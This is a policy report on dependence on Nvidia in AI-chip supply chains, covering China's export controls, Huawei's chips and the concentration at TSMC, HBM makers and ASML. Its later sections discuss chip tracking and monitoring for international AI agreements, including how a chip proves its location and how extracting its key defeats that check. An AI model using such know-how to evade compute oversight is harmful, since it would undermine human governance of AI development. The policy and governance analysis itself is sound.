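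On 17 November Nvidia reported that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the three months to 25 October and was no longer shipping any. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, gave no reason. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cites Reuters reports that about 600,000 H200s remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports, and that several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

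These figures are hard to reconcile. At the H100's price of about $25,000, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 chips, which fits the deliveries to the internet companies, but the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would cost about $15 billion. Nvidia may not count those chips as sold until the customers accept them, or Reuters' sources may have exaggerated. Either way, by late 2026 the Chinese government was keeping out more H200s than the US government was.

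### Smuggling and overseas rental

Chinese companies also obtained restricted chips through smuggling. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the researchers Grunewald and Fist that over 100,000 A100s and H100s were smuggled into China in 2024, with a wide margin of error. Smuggling continued in 2025, when press reports described shipments of at least tens of thousands of chips. If the 100,000 were all H100s, they would provide about a tenth as much compute as Chinese companies officially owned at the end of 2025. Epoch does not think smuggling could supply the millions of chips needed to close much of the gap with the American cloud companies.

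Rental probably matters more. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips after the controls tightened. Chinese companies could not buy the best chips, but renting them in someone else's data centre abroad appeared to be legal.

The best evidence of the size of this business is indirect. When the American government moved to restrict it in November 2026, the investment bank Jefferies forecast that Nvidia could lose $44 billion to $62 billion of data-centre revenue over the next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). At the B300's price of about $17,000 per H100-equivalent, that revenue would buy 2.6 to 3.6 million H100-equivalents, compared with the roughly 1 million that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. The true figure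 is probably lower, because some of the revenue comes from networking equipment and the new rule also affects buyers who don't serve Chinese customers. But even a quarter of the lower estimate would be a large addition to China's compute. Nvidia expects no loss of total revenue, because other customers are waiting for the chips.

The new rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that the exporter knows will give Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 758 H100s provide. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that data centres already giving Chinese companies more than this must obtain a licence within 90 days. It also reports that most advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence regardless of who the data centre's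 customers are, unless the buyer is American. The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States.

The bureau says its 2023 rules already prohibited some of these rentals, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls that position contestable. As recently as January 2026, the bureau did not treat cloud computing as an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act would give the bureau clear authority over remote access. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January, but it still needed the Senate's approval. It is not among the three export-control bills that Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) lists as possible additions to this year's defence act. The November rule therefore relies on older, less certain legal authority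 to do much of what the bill was meant to authorise.

### Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei designs China's leading AI accelerator, the Ascend. Its 910C model combines two chips in one package and performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That is roughly four fifths of an H100's speed and under a third of a GB200's.

Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 of its 910C chips into one scale-up domain, with a combined speed of about 300 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, compared with 180 × 10¹⁵ for Nvidia's GB200 rack. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the Huawei system needs 559 kilowatts and the Nvidia rack 145. The Huawei system is therefore 1.7 times as fast but uses 3.9 times the power, which works out to 2.3 times as much energy per FLOP.

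At 40% utilisation, the example run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would take about 186,000 of these chips and 270 megawatts. At 30%, which Huawei has reported for its own training, it would take about 248,000 chips and 360 megawatts. The number of chips is a bigger problem for China than electricity, which is less of an obstacle there than in the United States because China builds power plants quickly.

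A former congressman who opposes further controls writes in Townhall that Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. The article gives no source, but Epoch AI's data suggest the figure is plausible. Huawei supplied 3.2% of the computing power shipped by the major chip designers in the second quarter. If their total shipments were no smaller than at the end of 2025, Huawei's share was at least 145,000 H100-equivalents, or 290,000 over two such quarters. That is about half an H100 per chip, which is reasonable for a mix of 910Cs and older, slower Ascends. The example run at 30% utilisation would then tie up more than two fifths of Huawei's output for half a year, even if every chip were a 910C.

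Huawei cannot easily raise production. TSMC made Huawei's first Ascend chips, but the United States cut off that supply in 2020. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC now makes them with a process similar to the one TSMC used for the A100, two generations behind the process Nvidia uses for Rubin. Some TSMC silicon still reached Huawei through intermediaries, and TechInsights found some in an Ascend 910B in 2024. The November 2026 rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to use foreign factories, and a December 2024 rule restricts sales of high-bandwidth memory (Holland & Knight, 2024).

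Huawei has a counterpart to CUDA, called CANN, and its own framework, MindSpore. According to Business Today's *Can DeepSeek’s Huawei powered V4 dent Nvidia’s $5 trillion dominance?*, switching to them from Nvidia takes much the same work as switching to AMD, but Huawei's software has had fewer outside users to find its faults.

Huawei's next chips will not catch up with Nvidia's. In September 2025, Huawei announced the Ascend 950, rated at 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and a system due in late 2026 that would connect 8,192 of them. By the makers' ratings, that system would match about 470 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, or six and a half racks of them.

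### What Chinese laboratories trained on

DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, is the best-documented case of training on restricted hardware. According to its technical report, DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, which were legal when Nvidia sold them, for a total of 2.79 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. The model uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 1/150 of the example run.

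DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 groups of cores on each H800, about 15%, to manage data traffic over the chip's slow links. That slowed the training but did not prevent it, which suggests that the 2022 rule restricted the less important of its two measures, link speed.

Huawei's researchers reported a comparable run on Ascend chips in *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025). Their model is close to DeepSeek-V3 in size, with 718 billion parameters, of which it uses 39 billion per token. They trained it on about 6,000 Ascends and raised utilisation from 18.9% in an early version to 30%. The cluster then processed 1.46 million tokens per second, or about 243 per chip. DeepSeek's H800s each averaged about 1,540 tokens per second during pretraining, more than six times as many.

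Part of this difference comes from DeepSeek's use of 8-bit arithmetic. Still, at that speed 6,000 Ascends would need 117 days to process V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens, whereas 2,048 H800s took 54. Huawei claimed the finished model was about as good as DeepSeek's R1. Huawei sells the chips, so it had a reason to publish a flattering result, but the paper gives enough engineering detail to make it credible that a Chinese company can pretrain a model of V3's size without Nvidia. No comparable document describes a run anywhere near the size of GPT-6 Astra's.

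Zhipu announced in January 2026 that it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator much smaller than its main language models, entirely on Huawei servers. Some press reports made the same claim about GLM-5, Zhipu's large language model from February 2026, but the work Zhipu itself described in detail was adapting the trained model to run on Chinese chips.

The accounts of DeepSeek's V4, which appeared in April 2026, conflict more sharply.

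| Who makes the claim | What they claim | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Its chips did some of V4's training | Huawei sells the chips and gave no proportion |
| DeepSeek | It has used Nvidia chips | It has not said whether export bans covered them |
| A team led by Huawei | It post-trained V4's largest version on about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs | The work was not DeepSeek's own |
| US officials and press reports | DeepSeek has used Nvidia's Blackwell chips | They published no technical evidence |
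| Unemployment Labs | V4-Flash, the small version, has numerical traces of Blackwell | The traces concern how training began |

The first two claims come from The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*. "Adapted for Huawei chips" may only mean that V4 runs well on them, not that DeepSeek trained it on them.

The Huawei-led team's claim covers only post-training, the tuning that follows pretraining and can need far less compute. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) attributes the claim to the Shenzhen government, which said the cluster had adjusted all of the model's parameters. At 30% utilisation, 1,000 of these chips would take about seven months to pretrain a model with V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters on as much text as V3 used. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*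 (Feng, 2026) reports that Chinese chipmakers have succeeded with inference but still struggle with training.

Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published on 12 November 2026, uses traces of a model's initial random parameters to infer which hardware generated them. These traces can survive in the finished model. The investigators recovered them from models that anyone can download, then searched for the combination of hardware and settings that would reproduce them. Six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell, while earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper. The investigators confirmed the match on Blackwell chips for V4-Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

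Unemployment Labs treat the match as evidence of training on Blackwell, not as proof, because a laboratory could create the starting values on one machine and train on another. That would be odd, though, and all four companies would have had to do it. The method also cannot show where the chips were. DeepSeek could have used smuggled chips in China or rented ones in Malaysia.

These accounts are more compatible than the headlines suggest. DeepSeek could have pretrained V4 on Blackwell, done some of the later tuning on Ascends and prepared the finished model to run on Huawei's servers. If so, V4 is evidence that Huawei's chips are useful and that DeepSeek still preferred Nvidia's for pretraining, the hardest part.

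DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to several unnamed industry sources cited by the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but returned to Nvidia for training after persistent technical problems, despite help from Huawei's engineers. A technical report showing that DeepSeek had pretrained V5 on Ascends would be the best evidence so far that Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's.

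### How far behind China is

The apparent effect of the controls differs greatly depending on whether it is judged by China's share of world compute, the share of its chips that are domestic, or the quality of its models.

Chinese companies owned 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, a smaller share than in earlier years, according to Epoch AI. That was about 1 million H100-equivalents for the whole country, less than Anthropic alone was using.

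Epoch reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as China's main source of AI compute, measured by rated speed. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that domestic chips had taken more than half of the Chinese market by July 2026. This share partly reflects export controls and Beijing's own import limits, because Huawei's chips gain market share when Nvidia's are kept out. It is therefore weak evidence of which chips customers would choose if they could buy either.

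Prices are better evidence that Chinese buyers cannot easily replace Nvidia's chips. *China's Nvidia H200 Bottleneck Deepens* (Sen) reports that by late October 2026 a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in China, about $900,000 and three times as much as a year earlier. That is around $112,000 per chip, several times the normal price even after allowing for the rest of the server. Servers with restricted Blackwell chips cost about $3 million. If those also hold eight chips, buyers paid roughly ten times what the chips would cost elsewhere. Some of the increase comes from a general shortage of compute in China, but buyers would be unlikely to pay so much for Nvidia's chips if Huawei's did the same work and were easy to get.

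The gap in model performance is much smaller than the gap in compute. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. DeepSeek's own claims for V4 imply a shorter lag. It reported that V4-Pro beat all other open models on tests of world knowledge and trailed only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro among closed models. But developers choose which tests to publish, and a model that scores well on world knowledge may be worse at long programming tasks.

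Seven months is a much shorter delay than the formula for converting a compute shortage into a delay would give. If one Chinese laboratory could use a fifth of the country's compute at the end of 2025, it had 200,000 H100-equivalents, compared with OpenAI's 1.74 million. At a growth rate of 4.2-fold a year, that shortage would put it about 18 months behind. A seven-month delay corresponds to OpenAI having only 2.3 times as much compute. The fifth is a guess, but the laboratory would need an implausible three quarters of all the compute in China to bring the gap down that far. Something other than officially owned chips must have made up much of the difference.

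Rented compute and better training methods could both help explain the gap. DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic and a mixture-of-experts design to reduce its need for chips. Business Today reports that V4-Pro needs 27% of the computing power of its predecessor on very long texts. American laboratories use similar methods, though, which limits how much of the gap these methods can explain.

Distillation also helps developers who are behind, because they can skip some of the experiments that the stronger model required. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many months this saves. In April 2026 the White House accused China of stealing American laboratories' intellectual property on an industrial scale. DeepSeek says it has not intentionally used text generated by OpenAI's models. In October members of both parties in Congress proposed a bill that would have an American standards agency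 develop guidance against such copying (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

### Two readings of the Chinese case

China's experience supports the view that Nvidia's chips are hard to replace. The country has a government determined to be self-sufficient, a large electronics industry and some of the world's best AI researchers. Yet four years after the first export controls, its laboratories still seem to pretrain their best models on Nvidia hardware and pay enormous premiums for it. Their switching time, as the term is used for chokepoints, is therefore at least four years. Recent orders also fit this view. Sen cites a Reuters report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that the export rules still allow, for over $35 billion.

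The opposing argument is that the export controls created the replacement for Nvidia's chips. A Townhall article compares the controls to a 1998 American law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them that way. The article argues that the chip controls gave Huawei a similar opportunity. Jensen Huang made much the same argument as Nvidia's chief executive, saying it would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first, because developers elsewhere might then build on Chinese hardware too.

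This argument is partly right. Chinese laboratories had little reason to work through the Ascend's faults when they could buy H100s, and every one that does so now improves Huawei's software for the next customer. Beijing's refusal to admit 600,000 H200s shows that it considers a protected market for domestic chips worth a serious loss of compute. But the satellite comparison is imperfect, because Europe could already build good satellites in 1998, whereas SMIC can't make chips like TSMC's, and the same controls limit its ability to learn. Beijing had also been subsidising its chip industry long before 2022, so some of Huawei's growth would have happened without the controls.

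Both readings can be right about different periods. The controls appear to have kept China short of compute from 2023 to 2026 while making it more likely that China will have a usable alternative to Nvidia GPUs around 2030. Whether that trade-off was worthwhile depends mostly on how much the years before then matter.

The Chinese case is harder to apply to an American laboratory. It understates the harm of losing Nvidia, because Chinese companies never lost it completely. They could still use H800s, H20s, smuggled H100s and rented Blackwells, and a laboratory with none of these would have fallen further behind. But it also overstates how hard Nvidia is to replace, because China lost the other suppliers at the same time. The American rules also cover AMD's fastest chips, and Google would need a licence to supply TPUs. Huawei had to develop its own chips and software while losing access to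 the best factory and the best memory. An American laboratory would be in a comparable position only if it lost access to TSMC too.

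## Nvidia compared with the suppliers behind it

Huawei has a usable training chip but cannot get enough units made, which suggests that Nvidia's suppliers may be harder to replace than Nvidia itself.

### Concentration at each step

Akimitsu compares the steps of the supply chain using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares in per cent. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) scores 4,174, as would a market split 57%, 22% and 21% among three firms (3,249 + 484 + 441). Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equally large firms that would produce the same score, which is 2.4 for HBM. TSMC does about 90% of advanced packaging, so that step scores 8,100, equivalent to 1.2 firms. ASML has no competitor in extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, so lithography scores the maximum of 10,000.

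Akimitsu gives no index for accelerators, only an analysts' estimate that one unnamed firm, which must be Nvidia, has about 86% of the market. That is well above Nvidia's 62.5% share by computing power, probably because analysts usually count revenue and may have left out Google's TPUs. The choice of measure affects how Nvidia ranks against its suppliers. An 86% share gives an index of at least 7,396, not far below packaging's, while the shares by computing power give about 4,600, close to HBM's.

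The table rates each step on the four conditions for a chokepoint. The ratings are judgements, and most of the concentration figures are Akimitsu's.

| Step | Concentrated | Necessary for frontier training | Slow to replace | Someone can withhold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design (Nvidia) | High: 86%, or 62.5% by computing power | Medium: Google trains without it | Medium: about a year or more without existing contracts | High: Nvidia, US government |
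| Leading-edge manufacturing (TSMC) | High: about 90% | High | High: years | High: TSMC, Taiwanese and US governments |
| Advanced packaging (TSMC) | High: about 90%, index 8,100 | High | Medium to high: TSMC expands quickly, but no rival matches its scale | High: the same as for manufacturing |
| HBM (SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron) | High: index 4,174 | High | High: all three are sold out | Medium: no maker controls all of it, but governments can restrict exports |
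| EUV lithography (ASML) | Very high: index about 10,000 | High for new factories, low for chips already in production | Very high | High: ASML, Dutch and US governments |
| Electric power | Low worldwide, high at any one site | High | Medium to high: years for new grid capacity | High at one site, low elsewhere |

Nvidia has the lowest rating for necessity, because its suppliers also serve its rivals. Power is the exception on concentration because no company sells a large part of the world's electricity, though each data centre depends on its local grid. Akimitsu cites research showing that a typical new American power plant waits about five years for a grid connection, up from less than two in 2008. Data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and may use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028.

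The index is a poor guide to what happens in a shortage. Losing the HBM maker with 21% of the market would hardly matter if chipmakers could easily buy more memory from the other two, but when all three are sold out, it would cut the total supply by 21%.

### What leaving Nvidia does not avoid

Like Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and AMD's GPUs all need TSMC's factories and packaging, and HBM from the same three makers. AMD's MI350 and Google's Ironwood both use TSMC's 3-nanometre process, and Nvidia is moving to it with Rubin. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's HBM and of TSMC's packaging capacity in 2025, though another Epoch page puts their share of packaging at 80–85% after TSMC expanded.

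A lab that switches from Nvidia GPUs to Google's TPUs is no longer subject to Nvidia's prices or its decisions about who gets chips first. It remains just as dependent on TSMC and the memory makers, and it also becomes dependent on Google's partner Broadcom. Amazon likewise uses outside design partners, such as Marvell and Alchip, for its Trainium chips.

If every laboratory switched its orders from Nvidia GPUs to TPUs tomorrow, TSMC would still have the same number of packaging lines, so total computing power would rise only if TPUs provided more of it per unit of packaging and memory. The main way to avoid TSMC altogether is to use Chinese chips such as Huawei's, but these also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

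### Which input is scarce

The bottleneck has moved. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main constraint in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC's capacity for CoWoS, its main packaging process, grew nearly fivefold, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025.

As packaging became easier to get, memory ran short. Newer chips carry much more memory, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the ASML machines to equip them.

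Ordinary chip manufacturing was less of a problem, although TSMC has about 90% of the most advanced capacity. The four AI designers used only about 11% of that capacity in 2024 and 2025, so they could outbid makers of phones and computers for more. This will get harder as AI chips take up a larger share. They have little room to do the same for packaging and HBM, because AI chips already use nearly all of both.

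### How advance orders favour Nvidia

When packaging is scarce, a chip designer's share of packaging capacity limits how many chips it can sell. Suppose TSMC can package 100 chips, Nvidia has reserved capacity for 60, and its rivals have orders for 55. The rivals can deliver only 40, even if their chips are better or cheaper, and the customers for the other 15 have to wait or buy from Nvidia. If TSMC could package 130 chips, the rivals could fill all 55 orders despite Nvidia's reservation.

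Nvidia's actual share is close to the one in this example. In *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*, Zuhair cites a report by the Taiwanese newspaper DigiTimes that Nvidia had reserved more than half of TSMC's CoWoS production for 2026, ahead of Broadcom and AMD. Epoch AI assumes a share of 63–70% in its cost model for the B200. Epoch estimates that Nvidia's share of HBM is even higher, having risen from roughly 45% at the start of 2024 to over 75% at the end of 2025.

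Nvidia can afford to pay more for this capacity than its rivals because it makes so much profit on each chip. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks the cost down as follows, with the last line giving the remainder of the total.

| Part of a B200 | Cost |
|---|---|
| HBM | $2,900 |
| Packaging | $1,100 |
| Chips and memory lost in failed packaging | About $1,000 |
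| Processor silicon | $900 |
| Other parts and assembly | About $500 |

At Epoch's estimated price of $37,000, Nvidia makes about $30,600 on each B200 before research and other expenses. The true figure is probably lower, since Nvidia sells most of its chips as part of larger systems with thinner margins. If TSMC doubled its packaging price, Nvidia would lose less than 4% of that profit. Broadcom would lose 14–18% of what it makes on each Ironwood, assuming an Ironwood costs as much to package as a B200.

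A rise in memory prices also increases the price of cheaper chips by a larger percentage. The B200 and the Ironwood each carry about 190 gigabytes of HBM, worth roughly $2,900. If HBM prices doubled and the chipmakers passed on the increase, a B200 would cost 8% more and an Ironwood about 24% more. In the last quarter of 2025, HBM made up 63% of component costs across the four designers, compared with 15% for packaging and 13% for silicon.

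Google could pay these price increases and still get its computing power for much less than Nvidia charges. The bigger problem is that TSMC may have no production capacity left to sell.

Advance orders also serve a legitimate purpose, because a customer that commits early shares the risk TSMC and the memory makers take when they build expensive production lines. If demand for AI fell, Nvidia could be left with components it couldn't use. Nvidia's orders haven't shut its rivals out either, since Google supplied a quarter of new computing power in the second quarter of 2026. But a start-up with a good design and no record of large orders would have trouble getting its chips made in volume.

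### If each supplier stopped for a year

The world's stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The next table estimates how large the stock would be if one supplier delivered nothing for a year, as a percentage of its size with normal deliveries. It assumes that Nvidia provides 62.5% of new computing power and Huawei 3.2%, and that nobody has stockpiled parts.

| Supplier that stops | Rivals' chip output | World compute after a year |
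|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, and nobody takes over its production capacity | Unchanged | 56% |
| Nvidia, and rivals take over its capacity after 16 weeks | More than doubles | 87% |
| TSMC, both chipmaking and packaging | Only Huawei still delivers | 33% |
| TSMC's packaging alone | About a tenth of normal | 37% |
| The largest HBM maker | Falls by more than half on average | 60% |
| All three HBM makers | Falls to zero | 30% |
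| ASML | Almost unchanged at first | Close to 100% |

Running clusters would keep working in all these cases, and laboratories could start new training runs on them, though not much larger ones.

The two Nvidia rows show how much depends on Nvidia's place in TSMC's production queue. According to Epoch AI, a finished chip reaches the customer roughly sixteen weeks after TSMC makes the silicon. Rivals would need at least that long to increase output, and probably longer, because they would also need more circuit boards, racks and networking equipment. They would also need Nvidia's reserved capacity at TSMC. TSMC would presumably offer that capacity to other customers if a government had banned Nvidia's sales, but it might not if Nvidia were withholding its chips while still paying for the capacity.

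If Nvidia stopped supplying GPUs, Google would gain the most, because it has its own chips and would find new customers for them. xAI and Microsoft would lose the most. If TSMC stopped production, all the American laboratories would be affected at once, so their ranking might hardly change. Chinese laboratories would catch up somewhat, because Huawei could continue producing chips as long as it had memory.

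Buyers would keep receiving chips already in production for about 16 weeks after a halt in TSMC's chipmaking, or about eight weeks after a halt in packaging or memory production. Once production restarted, deliveries would take just as long to resume. A packaging halt would also create a backlog of unpackaged chips, which TSMC could clear only as fast as its packaging lines allowed.

ASML has the highest concentration score, but a halt in its machine sales would have the smallest immediate effect, because factories can keep using the machines they own as long as somebody maintains them. The damage would come later, when TSMC and the memory makers could not equip new factories. If ASML also withdrew its engineers and spare parts, chip output would start to fall much sooner.

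Of these stoppages, only a power failure would interrupt training immediately, and only in data centres on the failed grid. If grids everywhere refused new connections for a year, existing clusters would keep running, but many new chips would have to sit in storage. Owners could still replace old chips with newer ones that do more computation per watt.

### Who could use each chokepoint

TSMC could raise its prices or favour some customers, but it has little commercial reason to stop production. The Taiwanese and American governments could restrict whom it serves, as the United States did with Huawei in 2020. China could interrupt production by blockading Taiwan, which makes 92% of the world's leading-edge logic chips, according to Akimitsu. That would deprive China's opponents of chips without giving China control of the supply.

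ASML's position is useful for stopping a country from building advanced factories over many years, but not in a dispute that has to end within months. HBM is an intermediate case, since a cut-off takes effect within weeks but needs South Korea's cooperation as well as America's. Buyers can also prepare for a cut-off by stockpiling. In December 2024, as the United States was restricting HBM exports to China, Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, about 38% of the world's HBM went to buyers other than the four American designers in the last quarter of that year, which is consistent with reports of Chinese stockpiling.

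China also has a chokepoint, because it produces about 99% of the world's gallium. It began requiring export licences in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024. Prices outside China rose sharply, but AI chip production kept growing.

Governments would need different tools for different steps in the supply chain. American competition authorities can investigate Nvidia, but Akimitsu points out that they can do little about a foreign lithography monopoly or another country's refineries, which leaves export controls and subsidies for domestic production. Nvidia is the easiest of these companies for an American government to regulate quickly, even though others are harder to replace.

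### Concentration as a way to verify agreements

Some researchers want chip production to stay concentrated because it would help governments enforce an agreement to limit dangerous AI. Under the agreement that *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes, countries would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, move large numbers of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips to make sure they went there too. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers advanced AI a possible cause of human extinction. He calls the concentrated supply chain a "governance asset" and wants to preserve it with export controls on chipmaking equipment.

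Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the task into three parts: preventing forbidden uses of monitored chips, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. Concentration in the supply chain helps most with new chips, because inspectors would have few places to watch as they followed each one from the factory through packaging to its data centre. If monitoring failed, governments could halt production. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today. They assess only technical feasibility, not the legal and commercial obstacles, which may well be larger.

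Finding existing chips is harder. By one account, public research has located the facilities that hold 15% of the world's frontier AI chips and identified the owners of about 78%. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

Today's unknown chips will matter less as the total stock grows. If the stock keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, the chips that exist now will make up only 9% of it in two years. But better training methods will let those chips do more. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three to 60 each year. Even at the low end, 10,000 hidden chips could do in two years what would take 90,000 today. An agreement based on production tracking would therefore work best if it started early, and it would need to lower its limit on training compute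 over time.

Ease of monitoring is a much stronger argument for concentration in manufacturing, packaging and memory than for Nvidia's dominance. If Nvidia lost half its sales to Google and AMD, inspectors at TSMC's packaging plants would still see almost every chip. A government could therefore encourage competition among chip designers without making production harder to monitor.

One objection is that concentration is bad for competition. Cen and colleagues warn that a few companies can set the terms of access for others and keep out new competitors. Inspection could reinforce this if it required procedures that only established manufacturers could afford. Governments might also become reluctant to approve a second packaging company, since it would be one more to inspect.

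Supply security is a more serious concern. Cen and colleagues also note that chokepoints can turn a local shock into a failure of the whole system. In the thought experiment, a year without TSMC would leave the world with a third of the compute it would otherwise have. If production stays concentrated enough for governments to halt it by agreement, an earthquake or a war could halt it too. A few more inspected factories in other countries would greatly reduce that risk and add little to the inspectors' work. Barnett's minimum demand, that chipmaking equipment go only to countries likely to accept inspections, would allow this.

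The remaining objection is that using a chokepoint gives others a reason to replace it. Mulani (2025), in *An Evolving AI Supply Chain*, expects countries and companies to invest in alternatives over the next decade, partly for this reason. The Chinese government's support for Huawei is the clearest example. Barnett replies that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature, but that is more reassuring about new inventions than about a country copying methods that already work.

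Even so, a Chinese alternative would not necessarily ruin an international agreement. Advanced chip factories are too large to hide easily, and inspectors could visit SMIC's as well as TSMC's if China were a party. But China's own factories would end America's ability to impose limits without China's consent. And the more the United States uses the supply chain to hold China back, the less reason China has to remain dependent on it for the sake of a future agreement.

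### What the designer can do that the factory cannot

TSMC can count the chips it makes and stop making them, but its customers design them. A government that wants chips to report their location or block certain workloads therefore needs the designer's cooperation.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains how a chip could prove its location. Servers at known places send the chip a message, and it signs its reply with a secret key. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem farther away. The method fails if somebody extracts the key, because another device near the server could then reply in the chip's place. The feature would have to be built into new chips or added as a second processor,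 so it would not work on unmodified chips.

Designers could also limit what groups of chips can do together. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow connection to the outside. Such a group could run a trained model, because text takes up little data, but it could not contribute efficiently to a large training run. In 2024 they judged that this would need only minor changes to existing technology, whereas most of the methods they reviewed needed years of development.

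A rule that applied only to Nvidia would miss more than a third of new computing power. AMD, Google and Amazon are also American, so one US law could cover nearly all the rest, though not Huawei's chips. Nvidia also keeps supplying software for its chips after it sells them. If it withheld updates, existing clusters would gradually become less useful, although the installed software would still run.

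Nvidia also knows more than TSMC about where the chips go. TSMC's customers are mostly chip designers, so it may not know who will end up using a chip. Nvidia knows who buys from it, but less about what happens when a server maker or a small cloud company resells its products. Large numbers of chips can escape its notice, as with the estimated 100,000 smuggled into China in 2024. Barnett suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and offering them cloud access instead, which would keep the hardware in large data centres that are easy to monitor. Custom chips are mostly offered through the cloud already, so Google and Amazon probably know where nearly all of theirs are.

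## How long the dependence is likely to last

People who say that the dependence on Nvidia will last may be making any of three forecasts. The market forecast is that Nvidia will keep supplying more than half of the world's new AI computing power. The training forecast is that labs without training chips of their own will still need Nvidia's for frontier training runs. The control forecast is that one government, in practice the American one, will still be able to decide who gets enough chips for such a run.

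Any of these forecasts could be wrong while the others are right. Google could double its output of TPUs, keep most of them for itself and push Nvidia below half of the market, while everyone else kept training on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia could also keep its present 62.5% share even if any laboratory could rent enough TPUs or AMD GPUs to train without it. If Nvidia lost most of its sales to AMD, Google and Amazon, the American government would lose little control, because all three are American companies. The government could also lose its hold over Chinese laboratories while Nvidia's sales everywhere else grew rapidly.

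Contracts and product plans give some view of the next three years, to late 2029, and very little beyond that.

### What the laboratories have ordered

The evidence most often cited for a decline is a November 2026 report by JPMorgan's Michael Cembalest, which gives two figures that measure different things. According to Eastmoney's *摩根大通分析师：英伟达AI算力合约份额从83%降至39%* (2026), the earlier figure, 83%, is Nvidia's share of all AI-chip revenue, while the later one, 39%, is its share of only the hardware that frontier laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to buy or rent. NDTV Profit reports the change as a fall in Nvidia's share of leading AI developers' future computing agreements, from more than 80% in 2023–2025 to 39%.

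Nvidia's high prices raise its share of revenue. If its systems brought in twice as much chip revenue per gigawatt as its rivals' systems, 39% of the gigawatts would still bring in 56% of the revenue. Part of the apparent fall in Nvidia's share therefore comes from switching the measure from revenue to gigawatts.

Eastmoney gives the remaining shares as 24% for Broadcom's custom chips, 16% for TPUs, 15% for AMD and 6% for Trainium. It does not name the unit, but the percentages are consistent with shares of total gigawatts. If OpenAI's 10-gigawatt contract with Broadcom accounts for all of Broadcom's 24%, the total is about 42 gigawatts. AMD's 15% is then about 6 gigawatts, the size of its contract with OpenAI alone, so its contract with Anthropic seems to be missing. Trainium's 6% is about 2.5 gigawatts, half of what Amazon may provide to Anthropic. Omissions like these may explain why Nvidia's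 share was only 28% in the revised version of the report that Exame described.

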